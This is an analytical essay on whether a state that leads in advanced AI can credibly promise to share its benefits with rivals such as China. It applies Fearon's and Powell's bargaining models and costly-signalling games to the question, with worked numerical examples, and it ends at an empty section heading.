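# Promises to share the benefits of advanced AI, and whether they would survive a decisive lead

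## What would be shared, and why the promise is hard to believe

International AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI beyond the few countries and companies that build the most capable systems. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) found support for it from a United Nations advisory body, the Chinese government and officials of the Trump administration, as well as in OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's mission statement. Some of these supporters see it as aid, and others as a bargain in which a state that expects to lead in advanced AI offers other states part of its future gains in exchange for restraint.

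Suppose the United States is that leader and China the recipient. The United States wants China to stop its own work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and offers in return a share of the wealth that American systems will produce. China would have to halt its programme now, while the United States would pay later, out of income that does not yet exist, and perhaps when it is so far ahead that China could do nothing about a default. Michel Justen's essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) considers almost this case. Justen thought that China might expect the United States to defect, keep the technology to itself and leave China with little in return for stopping, and that in a tense enough period China might prefer to attack American data centres while it still could.

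Some proposed agreements are less lopsided. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that both countries lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development while everyone keeps the use of current systems. In Justen's case, one side stops and the other carries on, so everything the recipient gets in return depends on the leader keeping its word.

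### What a leader could share

Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits by the stage of the AI industry they come from. A leader can share the resources for building AI: computing power ("compute"), data, skilled engineers and knowledge of how to train a model. It can share access to finished systems through consumer applications, models that anyone may download, or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's machines. Or it can share money, for instance through cash transfers funded by company profits or taxes, or through dividends from an international fund that owns shares in AI companies.

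Which of these a country wants depends on its goals. Countries that seek technological self-determination, the ability to develop and regulate technology on their own terms, have the most use for development resources, which would let them build systems for languages and health problems that foreign developers neglect. Leaders in AI guard these resources because a competitor would need them too. Each resource is also of little use without the others. For example, chips are of limited value to a country with nobody trained to use them.

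Access better suits a country that wants economic growth, because the country doesn't have to pay for development. But access can still be expensive. Dennis and colleagues estimated that a month's moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 at the start of 2025, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling fast. Money also supports growth, and a recipient can spend it on anything. But Clare, Manning and Dennis noted in a summary of the report that money may do little for countries that want to help develop AI themselves.

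The bargain with China has a geopolitical motive. Dennis and colleagues reason that states race partly because losing looks so damaging, and that a state with a share in the winner's gains has less reason to take risks or to race at all. They add that the recipient must find the commitment credible. They also warn that sharing technology that narrows the gap could backfire, because it improves the recipient's chance of winning and so may draw it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

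Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. On this view, people would be due a share even if their governments offered nothing in exchange. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distrust the word "sharing" because the arrangement may amount to dependency and leave power more concentrated in the United States and China than before. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) is meant to widen access, but it also limits what leaders hand over, because it includes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities in benefit sharing, alongside redistribution and technology transfer.

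### Benefits and power

A rival that abandons its frontier programme gives up power, and money may not make up for that loss. Justen therefore separates benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which strengthens the recipient enough to change it. Justen's examples of power sharing are model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), offensive military technology, and a veto over how the leader develops or deploys its most advanced systems. Justen concedes that the line between the two is fuzzy, and how it blurs depends on what is shared.

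Even a cash grant, which seems the clearest example of a benefit, can pay for chips, engineers or missiles if it is large enough, and Justen accepts that a very lucrative and irrevocable transfer starts to look like power sharing. But a grant is hard to take back only once the leader has paid it. If the money is due in ten years, the leader can simply fail to send it.

With metered access to a model, where the provider counts and charges for each request through an API, the leader stays in control throughout. It can monitor requests, filter answers, slow the service down, offer a model one to three generations behind its best, or switch off access entirely. This is benefit sharing, but users may lose access with little notice. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, an American AI company, from providing its newest models, Fable 5 and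 Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported the next day. According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), the order applied to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy on the same terms as to everyone else. By Anthropic's account, relayed by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity uses. Anthropic called this workaround narrow. The company restored access on 30 June, after the government relaxed the controls, Fortune (2026) reported. The government had cut off its allies' access to a technology within a day, though it broke no pledge in doing so, because the foreign users were customers who had not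 been promised a share of anything.

A recipient with a copy of the weights can run the model on its own hardware without supervision, and the leader cannot take the copy back. Justen lists sharing a copy of the weights as power sharing. But a recipient short of compute can make only limited use of the copy, which also loses value over time because it stays the same while the leader trains newer models.

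According to Justen, a recipient needs to trust the leader more when the leader can easily revoke a benefit and when the recipient can't tell whether it has arrived. A recipient of revocable access relies on the leader's goodwill for as long as it uses the service, whereas a recipient of model weights relies on it once. Dennis and colleagues add that this reliance can grow. A state that has built its public services on a foreign model may be worse off after losing it than if it had never had it, and the leader can threaten to withdraw it to extract concessions on other matters.

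Another difficulty is that some benefits are hard to verify. A government can count cash, but it cannot easily confirm that the American nuclear umbrella covers it until somebody attacks. AI access seems to fall between the two, because the recipient can see that the service responds but may have no idea whether the leader is keeping a much better model for itself. This makes choosing among technological benefits awkward for a leader, since recipients have most reason to doubt the ones that protect its lead. Sharing the model weights requires the least trust, but it gives away part of the lead.

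### No court above states

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a credible commitment as a state's pledge that its adversaries believe it will uphold. Game theorists use a stricter definition, which requires that keeping the promise be in the promiser's own interest when it falls due. A promise can also be credible because the promiser has made breaking it impossible. Sincerity at signing does little to make a promise credible, since a sincere leader may still find years later that breaking it is advantageous. International relations scholars call it a commitment problem when a deal that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

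Courts enforce many such promises within a country, but Dennis and colleagues observe that robust enforcement is often missing between states, and that the history of foreign aid gives recipients reason to be sceptical. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, exceeded that figure.

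Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that if great powers had no technical means of shutting down one another's AI development, reputation would be the main thing holding them to an AI treaty, and material pressures would play only a minor part. Reputation is most valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke regards as uncertain.

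Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A state that gained a decisive lead in AI could hardly meet that test if both sides expected its rise when they signed. But no court can compel a great power to respect the rule, and many treaties contain a withdrawal clause. Finke recommends such a clause for an AI agreement, with four months' notice, partly because states are reluctant to join agreements they cannot leave.

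A company's promise rests on firmer legal ground than a government's, because courts can enforce it. Dennis and colleagues think that AI companies would be more likely to honour a pledge to share profits if it were legally binding from the start, although their duties to shareholders may get in the way. But a company cannot make promises on behalf of its government, which can overrule it in an evening, as Anthropic found in June. The US government, meanwhile, could have little to trade beyond higher tax receipts, because, as Justen points out, the gains from AI may go mostly to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

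Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If this view is widespread, Chinese leaders will give little weight to a company's assurances unless its government backs them.

### When default costs the leader nothing

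Justen lists several ordinary ways for states to make their promises more believable. The leading state can build up a record of kept promises, admit inspectors as states do at nuclear sites, let the other party check its conduct, or ratify a treaty. It can agree to penalties in advance, perhaps by placing money in escrow with a neutral third party and forfeiting it if it breaks its promise. The two sides can also move in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. Inspection only reveals a breach, and most of the other methods depend on the leading state having something to lose, whether money, reputation or the other side's continued restraint.

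A sufficiently large lead could remove that dependence. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Both the breadth and the permanence matter for promises, because a state with a temporary lead has to plan for others catching up, and a state that dominates only in cyberattack may still need its neighbours' markets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an influential statement of the idea from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's series of essays, that a lead of mere months might be decisive if AI progress became explosive. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Analysts disagree about whether any lead in AI could give a state this much power, and Patell and Guest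 themselves call it far from clear.

Justen wrote in 2024 that the traditional tools for making commitments credible may stop working late in the development of AI, because the leader could break nearly all its commitments with few consequences. New weapons, enormous wealth and protection against nuclear attack would free it from the penalties that restrain a state today. Justen called the challenge formidable and placed it outside the essay's scope. Patell and Guest add that if AI brings massive growth, a sum that looks very large now may look trivial to the state deciding whether to forfeit it. That growth would also make a fixed payment easier to afford, so the leader would not necessarily default, but it would be under less pressure to pay.

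Other states may refuse a deal because they believe the leader could soon defect without consequences, "whether or not that's true", as Justen put it. To use invented numbers, suppose China values the promised share at 100 and its own programme at 60, and expects to receive the share unless the United States gains a decisive advantage, in which case it expects nothing. If China puts the chance of that advantage at 50%, the promise is worth 50 to it, so it keeps its programme. If the advantage is in fact unattainable, the United States would have delivered the share, and China has turned down 100 to keep 60. Had China put the chance at 30%, the promise would have been worth 70 and it would have accepted.

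Patell and Guest find some hope in the same uncertainty. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one against them, and any of these doubts reduces the reassurance they need. A rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to hold only until then. But Patell and Guest are discussing a promise not to threaten another state's survival, which a leader can keep by doing nothing. To keep a promise of benefits, the leader would have to go on giving wealth to a state it no longer had any reason to fear.

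## Bargaining models: when a coming shift in power defeats a deal

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI, as part of explaining why wars happen at all. Two states could agree beforehand to whatever settlement they would reach by fighting, and save the lives and money that a war would take. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what could stop two rational governments from reaching such a deal. One of his answers was that a coming shift in power can make it impossible to believe the deal will be kept.

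### Why a deal should beat a fight

In Fearon's simplest example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that leaves both with more than $30 is better for both than fighting. More generally, let the stake be 1, let p be state A's chance of winning a war against state B, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to each. Both states then prefer to war any division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B, an interval called the bargaining range. It exists even when one side is almost certain to win, though the weaker side's share is then small.

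The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that the two sides can divide the stake. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a deal is possible even when the stake is indivisible, because the two sides could draw lots with the same odds as the war and avoid the fighting. But the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the stake.

Powell concluded that rational states have two broad reasons to fight. The first is private information. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and may gain by misrepresenting them. If each of Fearon's two states were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has private information.

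Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Delaney argues that if the first country to build it could guarantee to share the resulting wealth, its rivals would find this very attractive compared with risking a nuclear war. On this view, the only obstacle to a good deal is the lack of such a guarantee.

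### What changes when power is about to shift

To study commitment, Fearon repeats the division in every period, indefinitely. The rising state, which here is the leader, proposes a split each time, and the recipient either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. Both sides value income in the next period at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the same income today. The leader's chance of winning a war rises once, after the first period, and both sides know this in advance.

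It is easiest to solve the model backwards. After the shift, the leader offers the smallest share that the recipient would accept instead of fighting. It may have promised more, but by then the recipient has no answer to a smaller offer. Before the shift, the leader can hand over everything there is to divide in that period, and no more. The recipient therefore rejects the deal and acts while it is still strong if

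W > 1 + δV

where W is what the recipient can secure by acting now, 1 is the whole of the current period's gains, and V is the value of what the recipient could still insist on after the shift. In words, the recipient rejects the deal if acting now is worth more than the most the leader can give it today plus the discounted value of its later claim. The size of the leader's promise appears nowhere in the condition.

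Fearon stresses that the recipient fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the leader to attack. Nor does it have to think the leader greedy or dishonest. In 1914, for instance, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. But Austria would have had to put up with whatever a stronger Russia did there, so the promise was not worth making. Fearon claims only that this reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

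Powell found the same logic in coups and civil wars, where each side can use force to lock in a share of the gains at the price of destroying some of them. With the leader as player 1 and the recipient as player 2, Powell's condition for a fight is

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

where M is what a player can lock in by force, B is the value of the whole stream of gains, and t is the present period. The bracket holds everything the leader could not take by force after the shift, which is the most it would ever agree to leave. This is more generous to the recipient than Fearon's V, because Fearon's leader makes all the offers and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Powell's condition amounts to saying that a deal fails when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the total amount the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

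### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader and the recipient divide one unit each year and δ is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10. Fighting reduces the recipient's payoff by 1. If the recipient has a 50% chance of winning, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

If the recipient's chance will fall to 45% next year, its later claim is worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The leader can offer as much as 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so the deal holds. The leader would give no more than it had to, which is 0.85 in the first year and 0.35 a year after that.

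If the recipient's chance of winning a war will fall to 5% next year, it would then lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. It would accept any offer, even nothing, so the deal can offer it only the first year's unit. That is too little, and the deal fails. Both sides would do better if the recipient got a permanent share of 0.45 a year. This would be worth 4.5 to the recipient and leave the leader 5.5, more than either could expect from a war at even odds. But once the shift had happened, the leader would have no reason to keep providing that share.

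The deal breaks down when the recipient's later chance drops below about 43%, so it survives a fall of less than seven percentage points. It can survive a larger fall if the recipient sets the terms afterwards. The recipient needs at least 4, and the table shows the most the deal can offer in each case, assuming that the leader would also lose 1 by fighting.

| Recipient's chance of winning after the shift | Leader sets the later terms | Recipient sets the later terms |
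|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.15 (holds) | 5.95 (holds) |
| 25% | 2.35 (fails) | 4.15 (holds) |
| 5% | 1.00 (fails) | 2.35 (fails) |

The prospect of a very destructive war can prevent fighting, though again only if the recipient can bargain. In Powell's version of the preventive war model, the recipient makes the offers and war destroys a fraction d of all future gains. Two very patient states then fight only if the leader's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of future gains, the rise must exceed 25 percentage points. If it would destroy more than a third, even a rise from 50 to 100 percent is too small to cause war. This is somewhat reassuring where both sides have nuclear weapons. But if the leader dictates the terms after the shift, it keeps everything saved by avoiding war, so the destructiveness of war does not protect the recipient.

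### Three remedies

A leader that wants the deal to hold can give the recipient more before the shift, slow the shift down, or leave the recipient with bargaining power after it.

The leader can pay more up front only from what already exists. When the recipient's chance is about to fall to 5%, the deal is short by three years of the entire gains, and the leader would have to make up the difference from other property. Governments used to make such trades. Fearon notes that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Most of the gains from AI lie in the future, so the leader would have to pay from its present wealth, or in chips and technology.

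Slowing the shift prevents war because the recipient keeps some bargaining power for longer, but it doesn't secure the recipient a lasting share. Suppose the recipient's chance of winning falls from 50% to 5% in nine yearly steps of five points instead of all at once. Each year the leader can then offer it more than it would expect to gain by fighting, so it never has a reason to attack. But the leader's payments shrink as the recipient weakens, from 0.85 in the first year to 0.5 in the eighth, and then stop.

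In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to a possible conflict between people and AI systems with goals of their own. Capabilities may jump as developers add data and computing power, or as systems improve themselves, and a bargain struck before such a jump might not survive it. Goldstein therefore proposes a cap on improvements in AI capabilities.

Only lasting bargaining power gives the recipient a lasting share. Fearon observes that a rising state can gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. European powers once had a similar practice called "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make balancing gains. In the model in Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011), where both sides know everything, shifts in power never lead to war as long as the states can negotiate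 over the sources of power, for example by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes.

Chadefaux reasons that if a war occurs, such negotiation must have been impossible or not worthwhile, and that third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility can all make it less worthwhile. AI looks like a hard case because if the United States held back its models to reassure China, it would also be weaker against everyone else. The chips that run a hospital's software can also run a cyberattack, so it is difficult to trade away their military uses and keep the commercial ones. In Justen's terms, this remedy is power sharing, which a leader that offers money is usually trying to avoid.

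The recipient could also try to protect itself by committing to fight later rather than accept worse terms. Fearon points out that if it could make this commitment binding, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. In the illustration, though, a recipient with a 5% chance of winning would be worse off fighting than accepting the terms, so the leader has little reason to believe the threat.

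### If the recipient would race instead of attack

A recipient that turns down a share of the gains may carry on with its own AI programme. Powell's framework can cover this case, because W can stand for any costly way of securing an expected share. Racing usually costs less than war, so it can be the better alternative, which makes the recipient harder to buy off. Suppose, again for illustration, that racing gives the recipient a 30% chance of the whole stream and costs it 0.5. Racing is then worth 2.5, so a deal that can offer only the first year's unit fails, even if the recipient would never attack anyone.

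In Fearon's model, the leader will grow stronger unless the recipient stops it by force. But a recipient that agrees to stop racing brings about much of the shift in power itself. This resembles bargaining over strategic territory, where a state that makes a concession today is weaker in every later negotiation. According to Fearon, Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. The Soviet Union attacked, and both sides suffered a war they had wanted to avoid.

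Powell, building on later work by Fearon, finds that concessions of this kind need not cause a war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. The risk of war comes from a single concession that changes the balance sharply. Pausing an AI programme is a smaller concession than dismantling it. If restarting a year later would still be worth 2, the deal can offer 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which beats racing. If restarting would be worth only 0.5, the deal can offer 1.45, and the recipient should keep racing.

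Countries with little chance of winning a race and no means of attacking are the easiest to satisfy, because they might accept almost any payment. But the same weakness means they could count on keeping only what they had received before the shift.

If a failed deal leads to a race rather than a war, the immediate harm is smaller and the two sides can try again the next year. But Patell and Guest note that governments alarmed by an American lead might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace. A race can also end in an attack without any further shift in power. Powell describes a situation in which each side can deter the other, but only by spending heavily on arms every year. If that spending takes 25% of the two states' combined resources and a war would destroy 20%, at least one of two very patient states would do better to attack to end the spending. In 1953, President Eisenhower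 wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that he worried the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In Fearon's simple model, power shifts once and permanently. A lead in AI might instead be temporary, which Patell and Guest think would make rivals easier to reassure. But in the model, a leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. Suppose the recipient's chance of winning falls to 5% for one year and then recovers to 45%. During that year, fighting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 to the leader. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.85, even if the leader takes everything that year and sets the terms afterwards, so the leader attacks. A gradual recovery would weaken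 this motive, for the same reason that a gradual decline weakens the recipient's.

The model also assumes that both sides know how large the shift will be. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and has states estimate future power from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the older models predict. The illustration gives some idea of why. If the recipient thinks that its chance of winning will either stay at 50% or collapse to 5%, the deal holds as long as the recipient considers the collapse less than about 17% likely.

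Informed people's estimates fall on both sides of a threshold like that. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, while a reader who had also investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10%. Two governments with the same forces could respond differently to the same offer just because their estimates differ.

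Uncertainty is more dangerous when one side can hide what it is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace holds. If they may miss it, a state is tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only when it is too late to stop. Rivals know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence. AI development is only partly visible. Delaney observes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it, and that outsiders will know even less once companies keep their most advanced models internal for longer. Delaney thinks more openness should generally help, though it could backfire if a rival discovered that the leader was further ahead than it had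 feared.

Finally, the size of the prize may change. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), two states can maintain a trade barrier that shrinks the resource they are dividing, which may weaken the declining state's motive to attack because there is less to fight over. AI could have the opposite effect by enlarging the prize after the shift. Suppose the yearly gains double from the second year onwards and the recipient's chance of winning falls only from 50% to 45%. Acting now is worth 8.5 to the recipient, but the deal can offer at most 8.2 because the leader can pay only from the first year's smaller gains. With a fixed prize, the recipient would have accepted a deal despite the same five-point fall.

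## Signalling models: which tools of diplomacy can reassure

In the bargaining models, the recipient knows that the leader will keep whatever it can once it is stronger. A real recipient may be less certain. Some governments might honour a promise that they could safely break, and such a government would want to prove this before the recipient attacks or goes back to racing. Saying so isn't enough, because a government that planned to cheat would say the same thing. Signalling models therefore centre on costly signals, which are acts whose cost either reveals what an actor wants or changes what it will later have reason to do.

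*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a government can signal its intentions. It can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. Or it can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

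Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with bringing the idea of tied hands into the study of foreign policy in the 1950s, though the practice is much older. Greek city-states in the Peloponnesian Wars exchanged hostages to back their peace agreements. Schelling and Fearon focused mainly on threats. A government that promises to share must convince a rival of its goodwill, which is harder than convincing it of a willingness to fight.

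### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the actor bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the actor does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Benefit-sharing example |
|---|---|---|---|
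| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to share AI tax revenue, which would damage the government's reputation if it defaulted |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a data centre and giving it to the recipient |
| Installment | Later | No | An irrevocable contract to maintain that data centre for ten years |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit that a third party returns as the leader makes its payments |

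Quek's example of a reducible cost concerns a threat. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them upfront, but recovers some of the cost if it goes to war, because fewer of its people die. Patell and Guest apply the idea to promises, so that the leader instead recovers its costs by behaving well.

Most ordinary diplomatic tools combine several kinds of cost. A public pledge ties hands by putting the leader's reputation at risk. A good reputation, built on kept promises, is also evidence about what kind of government the recipient is dealing with. Penalties agreed in advance tie hands if the leader would owe the money later, and are reducible costs if it deposits the money now.

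A ratified treaty is harder to classify. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways institutions might influence states, by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. The political effort of getting a sharing treaty through a legislature would be a sunk cost and might show that the government is serious. The damage to its reputation if it later violated the treaty would tie its hands. Merely joining an institution reveals less because, as Yoder (2026) notes in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a state may find it worthwhile to join even if it hopes to overturn the institution's rules.

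Advance spending can include three of the four kinds of costly signal. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year, is an installment cost. A data centre built for a recipient would involve both kinds of cost. It would also involve a reducible cost if the leader could later use the building to deliver the AI services it had promised, because the leader would already have paid part of the cost of keeping its word.

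Quek distinguishes irrevocable installments from those a government can stop paying. With the second kind, the government needs some way of tying its hands before anyone will count on the later payments. An annual share of AI profits is of the second kind. It can't serve as evidence that the leader will keep its word, because the recipient already doubts that the leader will pay it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four categories to AI policy in 2023. It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, continued accounting for the chips in data centres as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. These signals would mostly show that a government or company develops AI responsibly, so a recipient could believe all of them and still doubt that it would receive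 a share of the benefits.

### A game about a promise not to attack

Patell and Guest model the four kinds of cost in a formal game in the appendices to their paper. The game covers a promise not to attack and does not include any sharing of benefits.

There are two states. State A is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, and State B fears what it will do with it. State A has one of two types. If it is restrained, it gains nothing by using its advantage to violate B's sovereignty. If it is aggressive, it gains V_D. State A knows its own type, while B knows only the probability of each. The game has three stages:

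1. State A chooses how costly a signal to send. The size of the cost is m.
2. State B sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive attack. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
3. If B has not attacked, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If it does, B loses V_B, which is greater than c.

If A refrains, B's payoff is zero. The table shows the payoffs for an aggressive State A under each kind of cost. The payoffs for a restrained State A are the same, except that V_D is zero.

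| Kind of cost | B attacks | A breaks its promise | A keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Sunk | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Installment | −c | V_D − m | −m |
| Reducible | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

When the game models a promise to share, A is the leader and B is the recipient. V_D is the leader's gain from withholding the share, and V_B is the recipient's loss if it gives up its own AI programme and gets nothing in return. The term c is what each side loses if the recipient rejects the deal and acts while it still can.

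The game fits promises to share imperfectly in several respects. A restrained leader can keep a promise of peace without giving anything up, but a leader that promised to share must give something up every time a payment falls due. Even a well-meaning government therefore has some reason to default, so the types differ only in degree. The leader in the game also chooses only once, and a violation of B's sovereignty would be obvious. A leader that owes a share can pay late, pay less, or supply a worse model than it promised, and a penalty for outright default might not cover any of these.

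The recipient may also have less to lose. State B stands to lose its independence, whereas a recipient that never gets its share might be no worse off than if it had fought. If V_B were less than c, the recipient would accept the deal even if it were certain of being cheated.

A promise to share a modest sum could be much easier to secure than a promise not to attack. Domination might be worth an enormous amount to an aggressive state, but a leader that owes 2% of its AI income can gain no more than that 2% by withholding it.

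### How large a penalty must be

Suppose V_D is 100 and c is 10. If the leader has tied its hands with a penalty m, then breaking the promise is worth 100 − m to an aggressive leader, and keeping it is worth zero. The aggressive leader keeps its word only if m is at least 100. In general, a penalty binds an aggressive leader only if

m ≥ V_D

With a penalty of 60, an aggressive leader would make the promise, break it and still gain 40. With a penalty of 100 or more, both types make the promise and keep it, and the recipient has no reason to attack. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types behave alike. The recipient learns nothing about the leader's intentions, but it doesn't need to, because the penalty would restrain either type.

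Reducible costs have the same threshold, so a returnable deposit of 100 would also work. Patell and Guest consider such deposits more promising than reputational penalties because they don't depend on others being willing to punish the leader later. The leader has already handed over the money, though a dominant state might be able to seize it back.

### Why sunk and installment costs reveal so little

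Suppose the leader spends m at the start to try to prove its good intentions. A restrained leader would spend up to 10 to avoid an attack, because it would lose 10 in one. An aggressive leader would spend up to 110, because avoiding the attack saves it 10 and gives it the chance to gain 100 later. The recipient could screen out aggressive leaders by demanding more than 110, but this would also screen out restrained leaders, who would spend no more than 10.

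Installment costs fail in the same way, because the leader will bear them whether or not it keeps its promise. In both cases, the aggressive type gains more from appearing restrained than the restrained type does, so it will accept at least as large a cost to appear that way. Threats differ because a state that means to fight for a territory usually values it more than a bluffer does, and will accept a larger cost to show that it will fight.

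Fearon, quoted by Yoder, argued that governments find it hard to tie their hands over long periods because leaders and circumstances change, which may leave sunk costs as "the only feasible options". But in Patell and Guest's game, sunk costs don't help the recipient tell the types apart. Both of Fearon's original tools may therefore work poorly for a promise that falls due in ten or twenty years.

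Advance spending is more useful for benefit sharing than this suggests, though not as a signal. In the game, the leader's sunk spending benefits nobody, but a leader that shares benefits can spend the money on the recipient, which keeps it whatever happens. If the leader owes 100 and pays 30 in advance, it can later gain only 70 by withholding the rest, so a penalty of 70 would be enough to deter this. Paying more before power shifts is also the remedy in the bargaining models.

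### When a penalty can tell the types apart

In the basic game, no penalty can lead a restrained leader to make the promise and an aggressive one to refuse. Refusing brings on an attack, which lowers the leader's payoff by 10. An aggressive leader can always do better by making the promise and keeping it, for a payoff of zero.

Patell and Guest find an exception by supposing that keeping the promise would itself hurt an aggressive leader. If it leaves its advantage unused, its rival may develop powerful AI of its own, and an aggressive government may fear this more than a restrained one does. Call this cost r. In a sharing deal, r might be the harm that an aggressive leader expects from a recipient that grows stronger on its share. The types then separate if

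m ≥ V_D + c and r ≥ c

With V_D = 100 and c = 10, the penalty must be at least 110 and r must be at least 10. If r = 15 and the penalty is 105, an aggressive leader makes the promise and breaks it, because it loses 5 that way and would lose 10 in an attack. If the penalty rises to 112, it would lose 12 by breaking the promise and 15 by keeping it, so it refuses to make the promise and accepts the attack. A restrained leader makes the promise at any of these penalties, because it expects never to incur one.

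Separation therefore requires a larger penalty than the basic pooling case does, and it ends in conflict whenever the leader is aggressive. It also works only on leaders so hostile that they would rather fight now than be held to their promise. Yoder reports a similar result across models of reassurance: the greediest states tend to reveal themselves, while moderately hostile ones pretend to be friendly.

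The recipient can give a leader less reason to fake good intentions. Yoder suggests that a declining state could oppose a rising one to a limited extent however the rising state behaves, so that a hostile state gains less by feigning friendship. A recipient of AI benefits might similarly keep part of its own AI programme running however sincere the leader seemed, though this would also reduce what an honest leader got from the deal.

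The game may understate how much an honest leader gives up by tying its hands. In the game, an honest leader loses nothing, since it never breaks its promise. Yoder argues that real signals of goodwill usually involve some sacrifice even for honest states, because a state that limits its own forces or depends more on a rival is also more vulnerable to everyone else. A leader that pledged a fixed portion of its best chips to a recipient would face the same problem if it then needed them in a crisis with a third country.

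Leaders may also avoid tying their hands tightly. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty signed since 1945 contains flexible language that lets members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty, and that, given this language, there have been no clear violations. Compliance is excellent partly because the treaties require so little. A sharing treaty with an exemption for national security could have an equally good record while the recipient got nothing. Reiter's argument concerns promises to go to war, where a mistaken commitment could be catastrophic. An unwise payment would do much less harm, so governments might bind themselves more firmly to share money than to fight, though perhaps not to share technology with military uses.

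### The power shift problem

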